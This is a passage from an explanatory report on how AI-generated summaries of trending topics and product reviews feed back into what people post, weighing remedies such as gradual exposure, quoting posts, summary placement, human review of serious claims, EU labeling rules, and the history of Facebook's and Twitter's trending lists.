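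### Replacing the cutoff with a gradual display

The trending list in the earlier example had a cutoff of 250 posts, and listing a topic added 60 posts per round. With an outside interest of 100 and a *g* of 0.5, the same topic could settle at either 200 or 320 posts. Suppose the platform instead phases in the extra exposure, from nothing at 150 posts to the full amount at 350. The topic then has only one stable point, at 275 posts, so a single burst of jokes can no longer change where it ends up.

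In this example, exposure has to increase gradually, over a range wider than 120 posts. With a *g* of 0.8, the range would have to be wider than 300 posts.

A gradual display also helps when listing a topic reduces posting. With one, the topic that kept moving on and off the list would settle at about 231 posts. A platform could increase exposure by showing the topic to a growing, randomly chosen share of users, and the remaining users would serve as a holdout.

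The drawback is that topics that would otherwise have stayed off the list get extra attention. The topic that would have settled at 200 posts now settles at 275, so the platform amplifies it more than before.

### Reading more posts and quoting them

A larger random sample reduces errors due to chance. If half of the posts on a hashtag express some view, about a quarter of random samples of nine posts will contain that view in a third or fewer of the posts. With 100 posts, this would happen less than once in 1,000 samples. But a random sample can include more spam than a selection of established accounts, and it would have done little about the positive tone on Weibo, most of which came from the writing.

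Quoting posts instead of paraphrasing them would directly address how summaries are written. It could also have made Grok's mistake easier to spot, since fans who saw the mock victim statement would probably have recognized the joke about Klay Thompson. But a few quotes cover less of a discussion than a paraphrase can, and they draw a lot of attention to the people quoted.

### Where and how readers see the summary

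Putting a summary after its sources has the best experimental support of the display changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, summaries moved opinions about half as much when people read the reviews first. If the share of new reviews' tone that comes from the summary also halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, a summary bias of 0.23 would produce a lasting bias in reviews of about 0.08 instead of 0.23. This order is less useful to readers who wanted the summary so that they could skip the reviews.

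A review site could reduce imitation at lower cost by hiding the summary when someone starts writing a review. This would make the wording harder to copy, though what the reviewer read before booking could still influence them.

Showing the percentage of people who hold each opinion is riskier. It corrects the false balance of text summaries but increases conformity, so making a summary more accurate can strengthen the loop.

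A possible compromise is to show how divided people are without saying which side is ahead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which collected public views on how a language model should behave, used a simple index for this:

*polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|*

On this index, an even split scores 1 and a split of 80% to 20% scores 0.4, whichever side has the majority. Readers learn that most people are on one side but not which side, so they have no majority to follow. No experiment has tested whether this reduces conformity, and it hides the majority view, which many readers want to know. The index can also mislead when most people have no opinion. If 10% agree, 10% disagree and the rest pass, the score is still 1, so the researchers also made a version that accounts for passes.

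### Holding serious claims for human review

Markets can halt trading after a sudden price change. A platform could likewise pause a summary after a sudden increase in posts, but the increase could equally come from real news. The platform could instead pause summaries that make certain claims, such as that somebody has committed a crime or that a missile has hit a city. This rule would have paused Grok's stories about Klay Thompson and Tel Aviv.

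Reviewing only serious claims might be practical. If a platform writes 10,000 summaries a day and sends 2% of them to people who spend five minutes on each, the work takes about 17 hours a day. If each of those summaries has ten versions that need checking, it takes about 167 hours. The filter that selects the claims can also miss harmful errors. For example, a summary that wrongly calls a restaurant dirty may do serious harm without looking urgent.

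EU law gives companies another reason to use human review. The AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest but exempts text under human review or editorial control. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to have policies for such control and to ensure that a person or company holds editorial responsibility, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The two safeguards can work against each other, because a reviewed summary may lose its label. A hurried reviewer could then miss an error that the label would have prompted some readers to check.

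National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing these rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the EU's AI Office takes over in some cases, including when the AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The labeling and marking duties could make a loop easier to study, but they don't limit how strong its feedback can be.

### What Facebook and Twitter tried

Human review has its own problems, as Facebook found with Trending, a list of popular news topics it launched in 2014. Employees originally wrote the topic descriptions. According to Columbia Journalism Review (2018), one of them told Gizmodo in 2016 that editors regularly removed conservative news sites. Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias.

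Later that year, Facebook replaced the written descriptions with a topic's name and the number of people discussing it. Readers who clicked or hovered over the topic saw an excerpt from a news article. Facebook's *Search FYI* said employees would still check whether topics corresponded to current news events, so that #lunch would not trend every day. The change removed the writing step, but it also showed every reader a count. The count included shares, so people who shared a story because it was trending would have made the topic look more popular to the next reader.

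Facebook removed Trending in June 2018. Alex Hardiman, then Facebook's head of news products, wrote in *Removing Trending From Facebook* (2018) that the feature was available in only five countries, produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers and had become less useful. Columbia Journalism Review suspected that the controversy also contributed to the decision.

Withdrawing the list ends the loop that runs through it, but also removes whatever people valued about it. A low share of clicks doesn't show that this loss was small, because many people may have read the topic names without clicking. Facebook's alternatives also had feedback effects. It was testing a "breaking news" label that 80 publishers could put on their posts. The label made a known organization responsible for each claim, but it could still draw extra attention to a story.

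Twitter faced a similar choice before the 2020 US election, when campaigners used the hashtag #UntrendOctober to demand changes to its trending list. According to Mozilla, Twitter responded by adding context. Software and curators selected a representative tweet for some trends, and the curators wrote short, clearly sourced descriptions. *Twitter to add context to trending topics* (Conger and Perlroth, 2020) described this as an effort to clean up a feature often used to spread hate and disinformation.

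Twitter said that people had tweeted "why is this trending?" more than half a million times in the previous year. The trending list prompted these tweets, and any that named the topic could have helped keep it there. A good explanation of why a topic was trending might have weakened this loop slightly, though half a million tweets a year is only about 1,400 a day across the whole platform. But a description could also have attracted people who would have ignored a bare hashtag. Twitter included no test of either effect in its announcement.

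### When speed matters

Delays and filters can do harm in an emergency. Zhou and Zhan describe how messages with locations helped rescue teams after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and how residents who needed rescue during Hurricane Harvey posted their addresses. Newer systems use language models to group and summarize such reports for emergency services. Delaying a summary to catch fake requests could keep a boat from being sent to the wrong house, but it could also leave real victims waiting.

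Zhou and Zhan conclude that these systems should look for corroborating evidence and accountable sources instead of relying on AI detection. Detecting AI use doesn't establish whether a post is true, since a person can invent a disaster and a real victim may use AI to translate a call for help. The corroboration has to be independent, because ten posts that repeat one summary provide no more evidence than one.

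A platform could treat urgency and popularity separately. It could quote a report to emergency services immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed, but keep the claim out of its public trending summary until independent evidence supports it. This would preserve most of the benefit of speed while limiting how many people could react to a false report.

### Who pays for a weaker loop?

A successful remedy can reduce engagement and so look like a business failure. In the discounting example, people write 241 posts per round instead of 1,000. X ranks trends to maximize engagement, so the change could score badly on X's metrics even if the list became much more accurate.

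TripAdvisor might benefit from making its summaries less prominent, because it needs new reviews to stay useful and people wrote 18% fewer after it introduced summaries. But a shop whose summaries increase sales has a reason to keep them at the top, even if the summaries make later reviews less accurate.

Complaints from users can also push a company to act, as they did at Discourse. But an unwanted notification is easy to notice and report, while a hotel guest is unlikely to notice that reviews have become slightly more positive, and even less likely to know that a summary caused the change.
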